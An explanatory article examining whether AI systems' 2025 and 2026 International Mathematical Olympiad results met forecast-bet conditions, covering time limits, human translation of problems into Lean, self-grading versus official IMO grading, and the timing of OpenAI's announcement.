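Running a hundred approaches inside one attempt differs from making a hundred attempts and keeping the best-scoring one, because the AI has to choose its answer before grading. For proofs in prose, Christiano let the AI write many candidates, but it had to pick one for the graders without knowing the scores. That choice is part of solving a problem, since a student who has two ideas also has to decide which one works.

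This restriction has little effect on a proof in Lean. Lean can check every candidate at once and discard the invalid ones, so one valid proof among a thousand attempts is enough. Producing more candidates therefore helps a Lean system more directly than a system that writes proofs in prose.

Christiano did let one success among a hundred separate companies settle the bet. This makes sense for a question about whether *any* AI can win gold, but the chance that one succeeds by luck grows as more companies enter.

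### Who finished in time in 2025?

Four developers gave full solutions to at least four of the 2025 problems and had something on record about their running times.

| Developer | Running time | Within 4.5 hours a day? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Yes, by its own account |
| Google DeepMind | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Yes, by its own account |
| Harmonic | Over 4.5 hours on some problems, according to a Manifold trader | No |
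| ByteDance | From two seconds to three days per problem, then four more days for Problem 1 | No |

In OpenAI's announcement, which appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei wrote that the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, with "two 4.5 hour exam sessions, no tools or internet". His colleague Noam Brown added that this model thinks for hours, while OpenAI's earlier model o1 thought for seconds. Google DeepMind said its model produced all its proofs within the competition's time limit. Christiano's equal-time rule was never applied, because both companies gave times for the sessions and not for single problems.

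Neither announcement gave the amount of computing used, and nobody outside the companies timed the runs. Google DeepMind noted that the IMO had confirmed its answers but had not validated its system or processes. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the organisation could not validate the methods, including "the amount of compute used or whether there was any ...". So even for an officially graded score, the developer was the only source for the running time. Christiano had asked only for a credible public announcement, which both companies had made.

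ByteDance was the most open about time, although its figures counted against it. ByteDance Seed (2025), the company's AI research team, listed them problem by problem:

- Problem 2, the geometry problem, took two seconds.
- Problem 5 took up to a day.
- Problems 3 and 4 took three days each.
- Problem 1 took four additional days after the contest.

The IMO certified 30 points for the work ByteDance had done by the deadline, with full marks on Problems 2 to 5 and two points for a correct construction on Problem 1. The geometry solution is the only one that ByteDance's figures clearly show was finished within the limit of 4.5 hours a day.

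According to *Seed-Prover*, the IMO committee required all submissions by 18 July, two days after the second exam. ByteDance used that extra time and still received an official score, so traders could not treat official grading as proof that an AI had met the contestants' time limit.

In the extra four days, ByteDance's system finished Problem 1, giving it five complete solutions, enough for 35 points and gold. Its medal therefore depends on the time limit. It had almost nothing after one morning, silver after three days and gold after about a week.

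Harmonic also had five complete solutions. Its *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* emphasised that software had verified the proofs, so no person needed to check them. According to its technical report, *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic got the most out of the system by using a model with more than 200 billion parameters, running many copies of the reasoning process in parallel, and sending failed attempts back for correction several times.

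Harmonic also retrained the model during the attempt. The system tried the main problem and many lemmas, and if the problem was still unsolved, it trained on records of those attempts and tried again. Christiano's conditions barred people from adjusting an AI after seeing the problems. The retraining probably didn't break this rule, provided Harmonic had fixed the procedure beforehand, since he allowed any automatic rule for choosing among approaches within one attempt. The running time is a bigger obstacle, because Harmonic needed all five of its solutions for gold, and at least one would probably not count if the Manifold trader was right that Harmonic had gone past 4.5 hours on some problems.

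Some Lean users wanted developers to disclose more than the time. Meiburg (2025) started *Harmonic*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server about that company's result. In the thread, David Michael Roberts argued that a company selling an AI should give its success rate and the conditions of the test, because customers would want to know if a solution took a hundred attempts on the biggest computing clusters.

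Joseph Myers also asked Harmonic to commit to publishing a list of the problems its AI had tried and failed to solve if the AI ever solved an open research problem. Andy Jiang found this request strange and compared it to asking a mathematician after a talk about all the questions they couldn't answer. Myers replied that publishing only successes would bias the evidence, and that deciding whether to use a lot of computing on a few problems or a little on many is a basic part of designing an experiment.

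Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, joined the discussion the next day. He answered questions about the Lean files and the statement of Problem 6, and otherwise encouraged people to sign up and try the system on their own problems. Those trials could show what the system can do now, but not how many hours Harmonic needed in July or how many attempts it made.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) introduced a much faster system on 24 December, describing it as more capable and more efficient. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance Releases Math Reasoning Model Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), the system proved the first five problems of the 2025 contest within 16.5 hours, compared with the nine hours human contestants get for all six.

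## Did it count if humans translated the problems into Lean?

Besides the three days, traders objected to Google DeepMind's 2024 result because people had translated the problems by hand into Lean, the only language AlphaProof could work in. A translator who knows the solution can put part of it into the statement, on purpose or by accident, which leaves the program with an easier problem than the students faced.

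### Why people did the translating

AlphaProof builds a proof one step at a time. After each step, the Lean software works out what is left to prove, and AlphaProof uses that to choose the next step. At the start, the whole problem is left to prove, so the search can't begin until someone has written the problem in Lean.

Google DeepMind had people translate the contest problems into Lean, although it already had a version of Gemini that could do this and had translated AlphaProof's training problems.

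A translation mistake matters much more in a contest than in training. *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024) announced the result on the Lean users' chat server. In the thread that followed, a user, Jason Rute, summarised a talk by Google DeepMind's David Silver. According to Rute, the company translated each training problem in many ways and didn't mind if some versions were false, because AlphaProof could practise disproving them. A bad translation of a contest problem could lose all seven points. One Manifold trader guessed that, with only one contest a year, the company hadn't wanted to risk a machine translation.

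Harmonic made the same choice in 2025, and its staff translated the contest problems into Lean. The company had a program for translating training problems, and its system Aristotle also wrote Lean versions of the lemmas it tried to prove. *Aristotle* acknowledges that these versions often contained errors, but a badly translated lemma only wastes some computing.

Experts make mistakes in Lean statements too. Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of Terence Tao's Lean-based textbook on real analysis and found four exercises that were false as written. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 IMO problems, wrote his own Lean versions of the candidate problems before the contest. He warned in Wieser's thread that statements nobody has yet solved in Lean have "a significant chance of containing mistakes".

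Translation can also make a problem harder. One of the Lean experts who had worked on AlphaProof pointed out that combinatorics problems are very hard even for people to write in Lean. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO. Myers later wrote a Lean proof of one of them, Problem 5, that was longer than any IMO proof in the two public collections he compared it with. His proof of the other, Problem 3, was longer still. A student could have solved both without spelling out that much detail.

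### Where did the 2 come from?

The argument about translation centred on Problem 6 of 2024, whose wording is in Compfiles' *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 6*. It concerns functions that take a rational number (a fraction or whole number) and give back another. Such a function *f* is called *aquaesulian* if, for every pair of rational numbers *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations holds:

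*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y*  or  *f*(*y* + *f*(*x*)) = *f*(*y*) + *x*.

Contestants had to show that there is a whole number *c* such that, for every aquaesulian function *f*, the sum *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) takes at most *c* different values as *r* ranges over the rational numbers. They also had to find the smallest such *c*.

The simplest examples, *f*(*x*) = *x* and *f*(*x*) = −*x*, are misleading. In both cases the sum is always 0, so it takes only one value, and a student who stopped there might guess that the answer is 1.

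A less obvious function in the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q6* rules this out. It rounds *x* down to a whole number, then subtracts the fraction that the rounding removed. For *r* = 1 the sum is 1 + (−1) = 0, and for *r* = ½ it is −½ + (−1½) = −2. The sum takes two values, so *c* must be at least 2. The rest of the solution shows that no aquaesulian function can produce three values.

The answer is therefore 2, and the Lean theorem that Google DeepMind published already states that 2 is the smallest whole number with the required property. A Manifold trader objected that the translation had given the model substantial help: "Part of the problem is to figure out what 2 is." Another trader agreed and was surprised that nobody else seemed to have noticed.

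The objection would have been serious if people had supplied the answer, 2. An answer alone earns almost no points, but it helps someone looking for a proof. A student who knows the answer is 2 can look for a function that gives two values and then concentrate on ruling out a third. All three problems that AlphaProof solved required an answer as well as a proof, so if people had supplied all three answers, only the 7 points for geometry would have been free of this objection.

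Within an hour of Wieser's announcement, Lean user Heather Macbeth asked whether AlphaProof had solved an "easy mode" version of the problems with the answers included. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that it had solved the hard mode version, and that otherwise he "would have been ripping the claim to shreds".

Floris van Doorn then wrote out Problem 1 in Lean with a blank for the answer and asked whether AlphaProof's input had looked like that. Wieser, who had worked on AlphaProof, said yes, and added that the team had also stopped the program from filling the blank with the wrong kind of object. By this account, the 2 appears in the published theorem for Problem 6 because the company published the version with the blank filled in.

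Google DeepMind's announcement supports this. It says AlphaProof solved the three problems "by determining the answer and proving it was correct", and that the system generates candidate solutions and then tries to prove or disprove them. The acknowledgements name the people who led work on "final answer determination". Rute's summary of Silver's talk adds that Gemini proposed the answers and AlphaProof tested them.

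These accounts are consistent, but they all come from the company. It did not publish AlphaProof's methods in *Nature* until November 2025, almost 16 months after the result, so traders who argued about Problem 6 in 2024 had to rely on a blog post and what people said online.

### Is guessing the answer cheating?

Some traders were still unhappy after they learned that the system had found the answers itself. One suspected that the method worked only because the answers were easy to guess, and that the 2024 contest happened to include several such problems. Another replied that people also make guesses and test them.

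Problem 1 shows how this works. Contestants had to find every real number α for which the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋

is a multiple of *n* for every positive whole number *n*. The brackets mean rounding down. Someone might guess that every whole number works. But for α = 1 and *n* = 2, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2, so that guess is wrong. The correct answer is the even whole numbers. According to a participant in Wieser's thread, Timothy Gowers, one of the two graders, said the program had generated many candidates and eliminated a lot of them with easy counterexamples like this.

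Guessing helped less with Problem 6, because the program could easily guess the answer but still had to do most of the mathematics. A single function is enough to rule out 1. To rule out 3, the program had to show that a smaller limit also works, which meant proving that no aquaesulian function gives more than two values. It needed the same proof to show that the answer is 2.

The sceptical trader was right to question how far the method would extend, because a language model is less likely to guess a complicated formula than a small number. But this limits what the system can solve, and doesn't mean that anyone helped it.

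A program could also fill a blank without solving the problem. For Problem 1, it could enter "the set of all numbers that have the required property". The theorem would then be that this set equals itself, which is easy to prove in Lean but answers nothing. So even when the statement is correct, a person still has to judge whether the program has really answered the problem, or a rule has to forbid such answers.

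### Christiano's test

Christiano's 2025 conditions, posted on Manifold, allowed people to translate the problems into any formal language in any reasonable way. If a human contestant were given the translation, it "should not provide any meaningful assistance over seeing the original statement". The translation had to stay close to the original wording and could not recast the problem in an easier form or add details. If the problem asked for an answer, the AI had to find it.

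The table applies this test to several possible Lean versions of Problem 6.

| Lean version | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the value of *c* blank | Yes | A contestant learns nothing new |
| A person writes in the 2 | No | The AI didn't find the answer |
| A language model in the system finds the 2, and the prover receives it | Yes | The AI as a whole found the answer |
| It leaves *c* blank but defines the rounding function described above | No | It gives a contestant the example that rules out 1 |

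Going by Google DeepMind's account, AlphaProof's solution meets Christiano's conditions. Gemini and AlphaProof were separate programs, but it seems fair to count them as one system because the conditions concerned what the AI did without human help. The result was one point short of gold anyway, and Christiano doubted that translation would ever be a problem.

The creator of the bronze-or-silver market had accepted the manual translation without setting a rule for what it could contain. Taken literally, that decision would let a company write the answer into the statement and still get credit. The traders who complained about the 2 were asking for a condition like the one Christiano wrote down nearly a year later.

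One trader wanted a stricter rule that excluded any result needing manual translation. This seems too strict for a bet about mathematical ability, since human contestants don't have to translate the exam either; they get it in their own language. But the rule would be reasonable for a bet on whether an AI can take the exam unaided, because reading the problem is part of taking an exam.

Christiano's test measures help to a person, so it can miss choices in a Lean statement that would make no difference to a student but could matter to a program. For example, Google DeepMind put all the conditions of a problem into a single theorem, while Myers liked to define some of them separately. Myers also noticed that his statements looked different when he had written a Lean solution to the same problem, because he had split out certain conditions to make the later steps more convenient. A translator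 who knows the proof could make the program's work easier in this way without giving a student any hint.

If every AI received the same Lean statement, none would gain an advantage from the translation. Myers (2025) published his own Lean versions in *IMO 2025 problem statements* on 16 July, the second day of the contest. He said that developers who reported Lean results without agreeing on a shared version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability of their results". He exempted AIs that read and write prose and use Lean only internally. He also proposed general rules for such translations in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, partly because he was dissatisfied that no documented public ones existed.

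### How the 2025 entrants got their statements

The question of who supplied the answers came up again in 2025, this time for more problems. Myers noted that all five non-geometry problems asked contestants to find an answer.

When Harmonic presented its results on 28 July, Myers asked in Meiburg's thread whether its AI had received the problems in easy mode. The company's video seemed to show a file containing the answer and to identify it as what the AI had been given.

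Harmonic explained its process more fully in a technical report in October. A language model with access to basic mathematical software first generated candidate answers, such as the constant 4 in Problem 3. Staff translated each contest problem into Lean by hand, and Harmonic stressed that they formalized nothing else.

ByteDance used much the same process. According to *Seed-Prover*, human experts translated all the problems into Lean during the contest. When a problem asked for an answer, ByteDance's language model Seed1.6-Thinking generated candidates before the experts wrote the Lean version.

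If a language model found the answer and people only copied it into the statement, both systems pass Christiano's test. The result is less clear if the model produced several candidates and a person chose among them. For example, if the model suggests 2, 3 and 4, and an expert who has already solved the problem translates only the version with 4, the expert has supplied part of the solution. If the system tries all three, or chooses one by a fixed rule, nobody has helped it. Each company described this stage in a single sentence, without saying who or what made the choice.

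The 2025 problems also weaken the complaint that these systems can handle only simple answers. Problem 5 asked which player in a two-player game could force a win, depending on the value of a number in the rules. The outcome changes at 1/√2, which is harder to guess than 2. Both companies' systems proved the result.

ByteDance and Harmonic handled geometry outside Lean. *Seed-Prover* explains that Lean lacked sufficient support for geometry, so ByteDance built Seed-Geometry, which describes a diagram as a series of ruler-and-compass constructions. People wrote this description for Problem 2. Harmonic's geometry program used an approach based on Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry.

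Christiano's rule allowed any formal language, including one made for geometry. But a geometry translation can give away a solution even if the problem doesn't ask for an answer, because many proofs depend on adding a point or line that isn't in the original diagram. In 2024, AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 by adding a point *E*, which created many pairs of similar triangles. If a translator had put *E* into the description, the theorem would still have been true, but a student who saw it would have had a large hint. That translation would have failed Christiano's test for the same reason as one that wrote the 2 into Problem 6.

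### Why the dispute didn't decide the main bets

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 models read and wrote prose, so they weren't given a Lean statement that might have contained the answer. Each model had to state its own answer as part of the proof, as a student would.

In 2024 Google DeepMind had also tried a Gemini-based system on the contest problems in ordinary language, and said the results "showed great promise".

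Christiano accepted both formal and natural-language proofs, and the main bets needed only one AI to succeed. Two companies reported gold with natural-language proofs, so nobody had to decide whether Harmonic's or ByteDance's Lean translations were fair. That question could have mattered only if both natural-language results had failed, and even then the Lean systems would have had trouble with the time limit.

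The drawback of prose proofs, though, was that people had to judge them. The mathematician Emily Riehl argued in Scientific American that formal proofs are "uniquely trustworthy", and Harmonic wrote in its technical report that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard for a person as writing one.

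## Who graded the 2025 and 2026 answers, and did a self-graded gold count?

IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's 2025 proofs, while OpenAI used its own panel of three former medalists. Both systems scored 35, the minimum for gold, with full marks on Problems 1 to 5, so losing one point on any of those proofs would have meant silver.

### How the IMO arrives at a score

Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), a Chief Coordinator directs the writing of a marking scheme for each problem, and the Jury must approve the schemes before the contest. A scheme sets how many points each kind of partial progress earns.

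vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, described the process from the inside, having been a coordinator at both contests. The coordinators for a problem first try to solve it themselves. They then have to guess what students will write, because no student has written anything yet. In 2024 vEnhance worked on Problem 5, in which a snail has to cross a grid with hidden monsters. The first draft of the scheme took most of a day and listed partial steps from A to K. For almost every script only two of those steps mattered, each worth one point, and most students ended up with 0, 1 or 7.

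After the exam, each team's leader and deputy leader read their own students' scripts, and the coordinators read them separately. Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy to agree on the scores. The leaders translate where necessary and make the best honest case for their students, while the coordinators try to give the same work the same score whichever country it comes from. The coordinators joke that the leaders are defence attorneys and the coordinators are prosecutors, but vEnhance found the meetings much friendlier than that.

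If the two sides can't agree, they go to the problem captain, who is in charge of that one problem, and then to the Chief Coordinator. If they still can't agree, the Jury decides. No dispute reached the Jury in 2024.

The host country supplies the coordinators, which creates a conflict of interest over its own students' scripts. The IMO therefore gives those scripts to the leader and deputy leader of the country that proposed the problem, who work with the problem captain.

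### Who graded the AI answers

Gowers and Myers, who graded Google DeepMind's 2024 answers, had both won IMO gold, according to Scientific American. Lean had already checked AlphaProof's three proofs, so the two graders didn't have to look for false steps in them.

OpenAI's graders had no such help in 2025. For each problem, three former medalists "independently graded the model's submitted proof", and a score became final only when all three agreed, according to a post by the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei that SpaceDaily quoted.

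OpenAI took no part in the IMO's official arrangement for AI companies. In posts Willison collected, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the IMO had emailed the company roughly two months earlier about a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language, and Brown said nobody had offered it a natural-language version. Someone involved in the official arrangement thought the IMO would have included OpenAI if the company had asked.

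Google DeepMind did take part, and said that the coordinators had used the same criteria as for the students' solutions.

### What one point was worth

Problem 3 in 2025 shows how a nearly perfect solution can lose a point. It concerns functions *f* that turn each positive whole number into another, with the condition that, for all *a* and *b*,

*f*(*a*) divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*).

Contestants had to find the smallest *c* for which *f*(*n*) is never larger than *c* times *n*. The answer is 4, and a full solution needs an example of a function that reaches it. An example with *f*(2) = 8 and *f*(4) = 16 breaks the condition, because taking *a* and *b* both equal to 2 gives 4 − 8⁸, which 8 doesn't divide. Changing *f*(2) to 4 fixes the example, and the answer is still 4 because *f*(4) = 16 is four times 4.

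Some students made this same slip, and vEnhance wished the coordinators had addressed it in the marking scheme beforehand. A grader without the scheme could defend giving such a solution 7 points, 6, or perhaps fewer.

Small deductions decided many of the students' medals that year. Of the 72 gold medalists, 45 had exactly 35 points. vEnhance estimated that everyone ranked 9th to 90th had essentially solved five problems, so about 18 of those students missed gold.

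A rough estimate of the risk for an AI comes from the 2026 scores that the British Mathematical Olympiad published for its team of six. Their 36 scores include 21 sevens and a single six, so about one nearly complete solution in 22 lost a point. If each of five AI proofs had a 5% chance of losing a point, the chance that all five would get full marks is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

which leaves a 23% chance of silver. One team is a small sample, and a model's proof may be more or less careful than a student's. But the estimate suggests that even someone who believed OpenAI's five proofs were essentially right had reason to ask who had graded them.

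Huawei's reported 34 points in 2025 were one point short of gold, but would have been enough in any other year from 2021 to 2026. A score of 34 could come from five complete solutions with one point deducted, or from four complete solutions and six points of partial credit.

### The case against OpenAI's graders

Thang Luong, who led the technical work on Google DeepMind's 2025 entry, argued that nobody could claim a medal without grading under the IMO's own guideline. That guideline is not public, as Kevin Buzzard also pointed out. Luong worked for OpenAI's direct competitor, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. OpenAI's graders could judge whether a proof was correct, but they couldn't look up how many points the IMO would deduct for a particular flaw.

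They also lacked other students' scripts for comparison. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that marks depend on input from the leaders and on discussion with other coordinators and problem captains, which keeps the scores consistent. vEnhance had about a hundred scripts to read for Problem 3 alone. A panel that reads one proof per problem can't check whether it is marking a small gap as harshly as similar gaps in other scripts.

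The 2025 scheme for Problem 3 was also harsh. Several times, vEnhance had to call over the problem captain to assure a leader that it really was that strict. Former medalists who relied on their general sense of how the IMO treats small gaps could easily have graded too generously.

OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it wanted a gold and ran the panel that awarded one. The IMO doesn't let the host country's coordinators grade the host's own students, even though those coordinators have the official marking scheme and would have to defend their scores to colleagues. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that people with inside knowledge of the process raised the self-grading as a problem.

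Requiring all three graders to agree protects against oversights better than against shared misjudgments. If each grader independently has a one-in-five chance of overlooking a certain gap in a proof, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.2³, or less than 1%. But if all three notice the gap and think it too small to matter, while the IMO's marking scheme deducts a point for it, they will agree on the wrong score.

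### The case for accepting the score

A marking scheme mostly determines how many points incomplete or slightly faulty work gets. A complete and correct proof gets seven points under any scheme, so an outsider can recognise one without seeing the scheme. That makes the dispute much narrower, because anyone who doubts OpenAI's score can check its proofs for gaps.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both posted their proofs online. In the comments on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one reader who went through both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 thought they would most likely all get sevens. The reader believed OpenAI's proof for Problem 4 was valid, though it often went in circles. Another commenter had read some of the proofs and found them complete. These comments are useful evidence but fall well short of a full regrading, since the first reader had not gone through Problem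 3, the hardest of the five judging by its place in the exam, and found the geometry in Problem 2 unpleasant to check.

OpenAI's writing style made its proofs harder to grade. The computer scientist Ernest Davis compared them to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. Davis thought Google DeepMind's proofs could go into a textbook with little editing. The IMO doesn't give points for style, but it is harder to tell whether a rambling proof skips a step or just puts it in an odd place.

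OpenAI's score was also believable because publicly available models were not too far behind. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* discussed tests by MathArena, a project that runs models on new contest problems. In those tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest, solved one of the 2025 problems when allowed to submit the best of four attempts. Other researchers got the same model to solve the first five problems by adding hints, such as a suggestion to use induction on Problem 1. These results don't prove anything about OpenAI's model, but they make five correct proofs from a stronger model much less surprising.

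In the conditions he posted on Manifold before the contest, Christiano said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. This standard is easier to meet than Luong's because it requires only that a reasonable grader could have given the score. A company that gave itself seven points for a proof with an obvious gap would fail it. OpenAI seems to pass, because it described its grading procedure and published the proofs, and nobody seems to have found a mistake in them that would clearly justify deducting a point.

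Luong's standard fits the word "medal" better, because the IMO awards medals under its own procedures. But Christiano and Yudkowsky were betting on what AI could do, and who grades a proof doesn't affect whether it is correct. A self-graded gold was not enough on its own to settle forecast questions that explicitly required official confirmation.

### What did "officially graded" mean?

Google DeepMind said it was in the first group of companies to have results "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators". A volunteer who helped set and grade the 2025 problems wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best". The volunteer argued that consulting a couple of coordinators is very different from submitting answers through a channel that the people in charge of the problems and coordination have endorsed.

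Part of the anger was about AI company employees reportedly approaching coordinators with laptops at the closing celebrations and asking them to grade solutions on the spot. The volunteer and *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* both described this, but neither named a company. *A brief perspective* added that no formal agreement or regulations governed how AI companies took part, and that nobody had explained what official certification would involve.

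The criticism fits the laptop episode better than it fits Google DeepMind's score. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed that score and said that IMO graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. ByteDance's certified score includes two points of partial credit, which suggests that someone applied a marking scheme, since a couple of coordinators glancing at a laptop would be unlikely to award them.

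Still, the arrangement differed from the coordination that students go through. A team leader argues for a student's points, but it isn't clear whether anyone did this for Gemini. Students' scores are published even when they are zero, but no public list showed which AI companies had entered and done badly.

Dolinar also said the IMO could not validate the methods, the computing power, any human involvement, or "whether the results can be reproduced". The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) reports that the contest's Australian host organisation pointed to his statement in response to the controversy.

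The table compares what an outsider could learn about the 2025 results from official grading and from OpenAI's approach.

| Question | Official grading | OpenAI's panel and published proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Are the proofs correct? | Yes | Yes, and readers can check |
| Would the IMO give them full marks? | Yes | Probably |
| Did the AI write them without human help? | The company's word | The company's word |
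| Did it finish in time? | The company's word | The company's word |
| How many attempts did it make? | The company's word | The company's word |

Official grading therefore settled only one question that OpenAI's approach left open, which was whether a coordinator would have found a reason to deduct a point. That question was important because the threshold for gold was 35.

### Tao's objection

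Terence Tao objected more to the conditions under which the AI worked than to the grading. In a post on Mastodon, he imagined a team leader who changes the exam conditions to help the students. The students still write every word of the solutions, but with some of these changes, a team that might not reach bronze under normal conditions could reliably get gold. Most of the changes have fairly close parallels in the AI attempts of 2024 and 2025.

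| Tao's change to the exam | Something similar in an AI attempt |
|---|---|
| Students get several days for each question | AlphaProof and ByteDance's system took up to three days on some problems |
| The leader rewrites the questions in a handier form | People translated problems into Lean |
| Students may use textbooks, software or the internet | Google DeepMind gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems |
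| The six students work on a problem together | Gemini explored several solutions at once and combined them |
| The leader suggests promising approaches | Gemini's instructions included general tips on IMO problems |
| The leader hands in only the best of six solutions | A model writes many proofs and picks one |
| If the team does badly, the leader quietly withdraws it | A company with a poor score can say nothing |

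A coordinator who sees only the finished proof can't detect any of this, so the objection also applies to officially graded scores. Tao said he wasn't aiming at any one result. He warned against "overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons" between AI models, or between models and students, unless someone other than the competitors controls the test. He also declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the company hadn't disclosed before the contest.

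He wanted the methods disclosed before the contest so that people would notice if an entrant quietly withdrew without publishing a score.

One reply to Tao is that these details matter mainly for comparing one model with another. Nearly all high school students would still score zero with extra days, teammates and the chance to pick their best answer. Such help can lift a strong competitor to gold, but it can't do much for someone who has no idea how to begin. So if a machine produced five correct proofs without the internet or outside tools, it has shown remarkable ability, whatever the exact conditions were.

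This reply works for most of the table, but less well for hints. A person who tells the model to use induction has done some of the mathematics, and one who gives a specific enough hint has done nearly all of it. One commenter on the coordinator's post said that merely including the number 6 in the prompt for Problem 4 would count as cheating. Google DeepMind described its tips as general, and OpenAI said it had used no tools, but neither company had published its prompts at the time of that discussion.

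Christiano posted his conditions for the bet before anyone had a result to defend, which gave the bet some of what Tao wanted for the contest. The companies had not agreed to those conditions.

### Perfect scores in 2026

By 2026 the IMO had a clearer procedure for AI companies, at least as the companies described it. An AFP story, published as NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, gives these conditions:

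- Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam.
- They had to submit their answers within a set time.
- Nobody could intervene while the AI was working.
- The companies sent the answers to the IMO's organisers for grading.

The last two conditions come from Xiaohongshu (RedNote). The story doesn't say how long the companies had, or whether anyone supervised the runs.

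None of this appears in the IMO's regulations for 2026. They allow deputy leaders and some observers to sit the exam under conditions set by the host, without counting as participants, but contain no equivalent clause for AI.

Xiaohongshu worded its claim to a perfect score carefully, saying that no large language model had previously achieved one under the IMO's "official judging process". The AFP story suggests that Huawei, which also announced 42 points, entered on the same terms, but quotes only Xiaohongshu on who did the grading.

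The same story reports a more casual test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He gave the 2026 problems to four AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The grading was not official, but he said on LinkedIn that all four scored 42 and concluded that the best AI had "officially moved well past IMO math".

Whether Xiaohongshu had the first perfect score therefore depends on who has to do the grading.

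| Standard | Perfect scores on the 2026 problems |
|---|---|
| IMO organisers grade answers submitted by a deadline | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, by the company's account, and possibly Huawei's Celia |
| The developer announces the score | Xiaohongshu and Huawei |
| A user or outside team runs the model and reports the score | Das's four models, and Claude Fable 5 in the AutoFyn tests |

Chen credited Xiaohongshu alone with the record, in a report published on the same Wednesday that Huawei announced its result. Under the official standard, it matters little which company was first, since both would have submitted answers to the same exam by the same deadline. Without official grading, it is even harder to say who was first, because anyone with access to a good enough model could have tried the problems as soon as they were public.

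A perfect score in 2026 was as sensitive to the grading as gold had been in 2025, because one lost point on any of the six problems would rule it out. If an essentially correct solution has a 5% chance of losing a point, a rough estimate from the British scores, then six such solutions would fall short of 42 about a quarter of the time. Xiaohongshu therefore had good reason to stress who had graded its answers, and it is reasonable to treat Das's four perfect scores as approximate.

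Gold, which required 29 points, was much safer. A strict coordinator could have taken two points off every solution from Das's models, and each model would still have had 30.

NVIDIA's officially graded score of 30 was more sensitive to grading, since it needed partial credit to reach gold. Those points would be the hardest for an outsider to award, because the marking scheme determines how much an unfinished proof is worth.

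## Did OpenAI announce too early, and did the timing affect any bet?

OpenAI announced its self-graded gold on the evening of Saturday 19 July 2025, within an hour of the students receiving their medals on Australia's Sunshine Coast. Google DeepMind, which had its proofs graded by IMO coordinators, waited until the next week to announce. Several people who had helped run the contest thought OpenAI had taken attention away from the students. OpenAI replied that it had waited as long as the IMO asked, but the two sides were partly talking about different requests.

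### July 2025 in Sunshine Coast time

News reports dated the same events differently because of time zones. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) put Google's announcement on Monday 21 July, while the Australian newsletter The Sizzle put it on Tuesday morning. Both were right because the Sunshine Coast is 17 hours ahead of California in July. The table uses local time at the contest, except for Harmonic's announcement.

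| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 16 July | Students sit the two exams | Undisputed |
| 16 July | IMO representatives meet the cooperating AI companies | Posts on X by Mikhail Samin, who quoted someone involved |
| 18 July | AI companies' answers are due | ByteDance's paper |
| 19 July, 8:25 am | Someone posts a screenshot on X of a chat about Google DeepMind also having gold | Time of the post |
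| 19 July, late afternoon | Students receive their medals | A volunteer grader's account |
| 19 July, 5:50 pm | Alexander Wei announces OpenAI's gold | Time of the post |
| 19 July, evening | Closing party | Joseph Myers, who wrote about it at 9:24 pm |
| 22 July, by 2:51 am | Google DeepMind announces its gold | A message on the Lean chat server |
| 28 July (US date) | Harmonic announces its gold | Harmonic's presentation |

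The exact times of the two posts on X come from a number in each link that encodes when the post went up. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown also said Wei posted at about 6 pm. The Lean server's times appear to be in UTC, ten hours behind the Sunshine Coast.

Accounts differ on whether the closing ceremony had finished when Wei posted. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that a coordinator told Samin that OpenAI had announced before the ceremony. This is probably a garbled version of Myers's complaint that evening, in the Lean chat thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), that OpenAI had announced before the closing *party*. *IMO 2025*, written by a volunteer, puts the announcement within an hour of the medals, and Scientific American puts it right after the closing ceremonies.

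Wei may still have posted during the last part of the ceremony, since these events can continue for a while after the medals. *2026年第67届国际数学奥林匹克（IMO2026）闭幕式举行* (任, 2026) describes the following year's ceremony, which also had performances, a film about the next contest, a flag handover and a closing speech. Nobody seems to have published when the 2025 ceremony ended, so we have only Brown's word that it was over by the time Wei posted, though his statement roughly fits the other accounts.

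### Three requests to wait

People in the dispute referred to at least three waiting periods of different lengths. The IMO's representatives don't seem to have given all of them to the same companies.

| How long to wait | Who wanted it | Who heard it at the time | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the ceremony ends | An IMO board member, according to Brown | OpenAI | 19 July |
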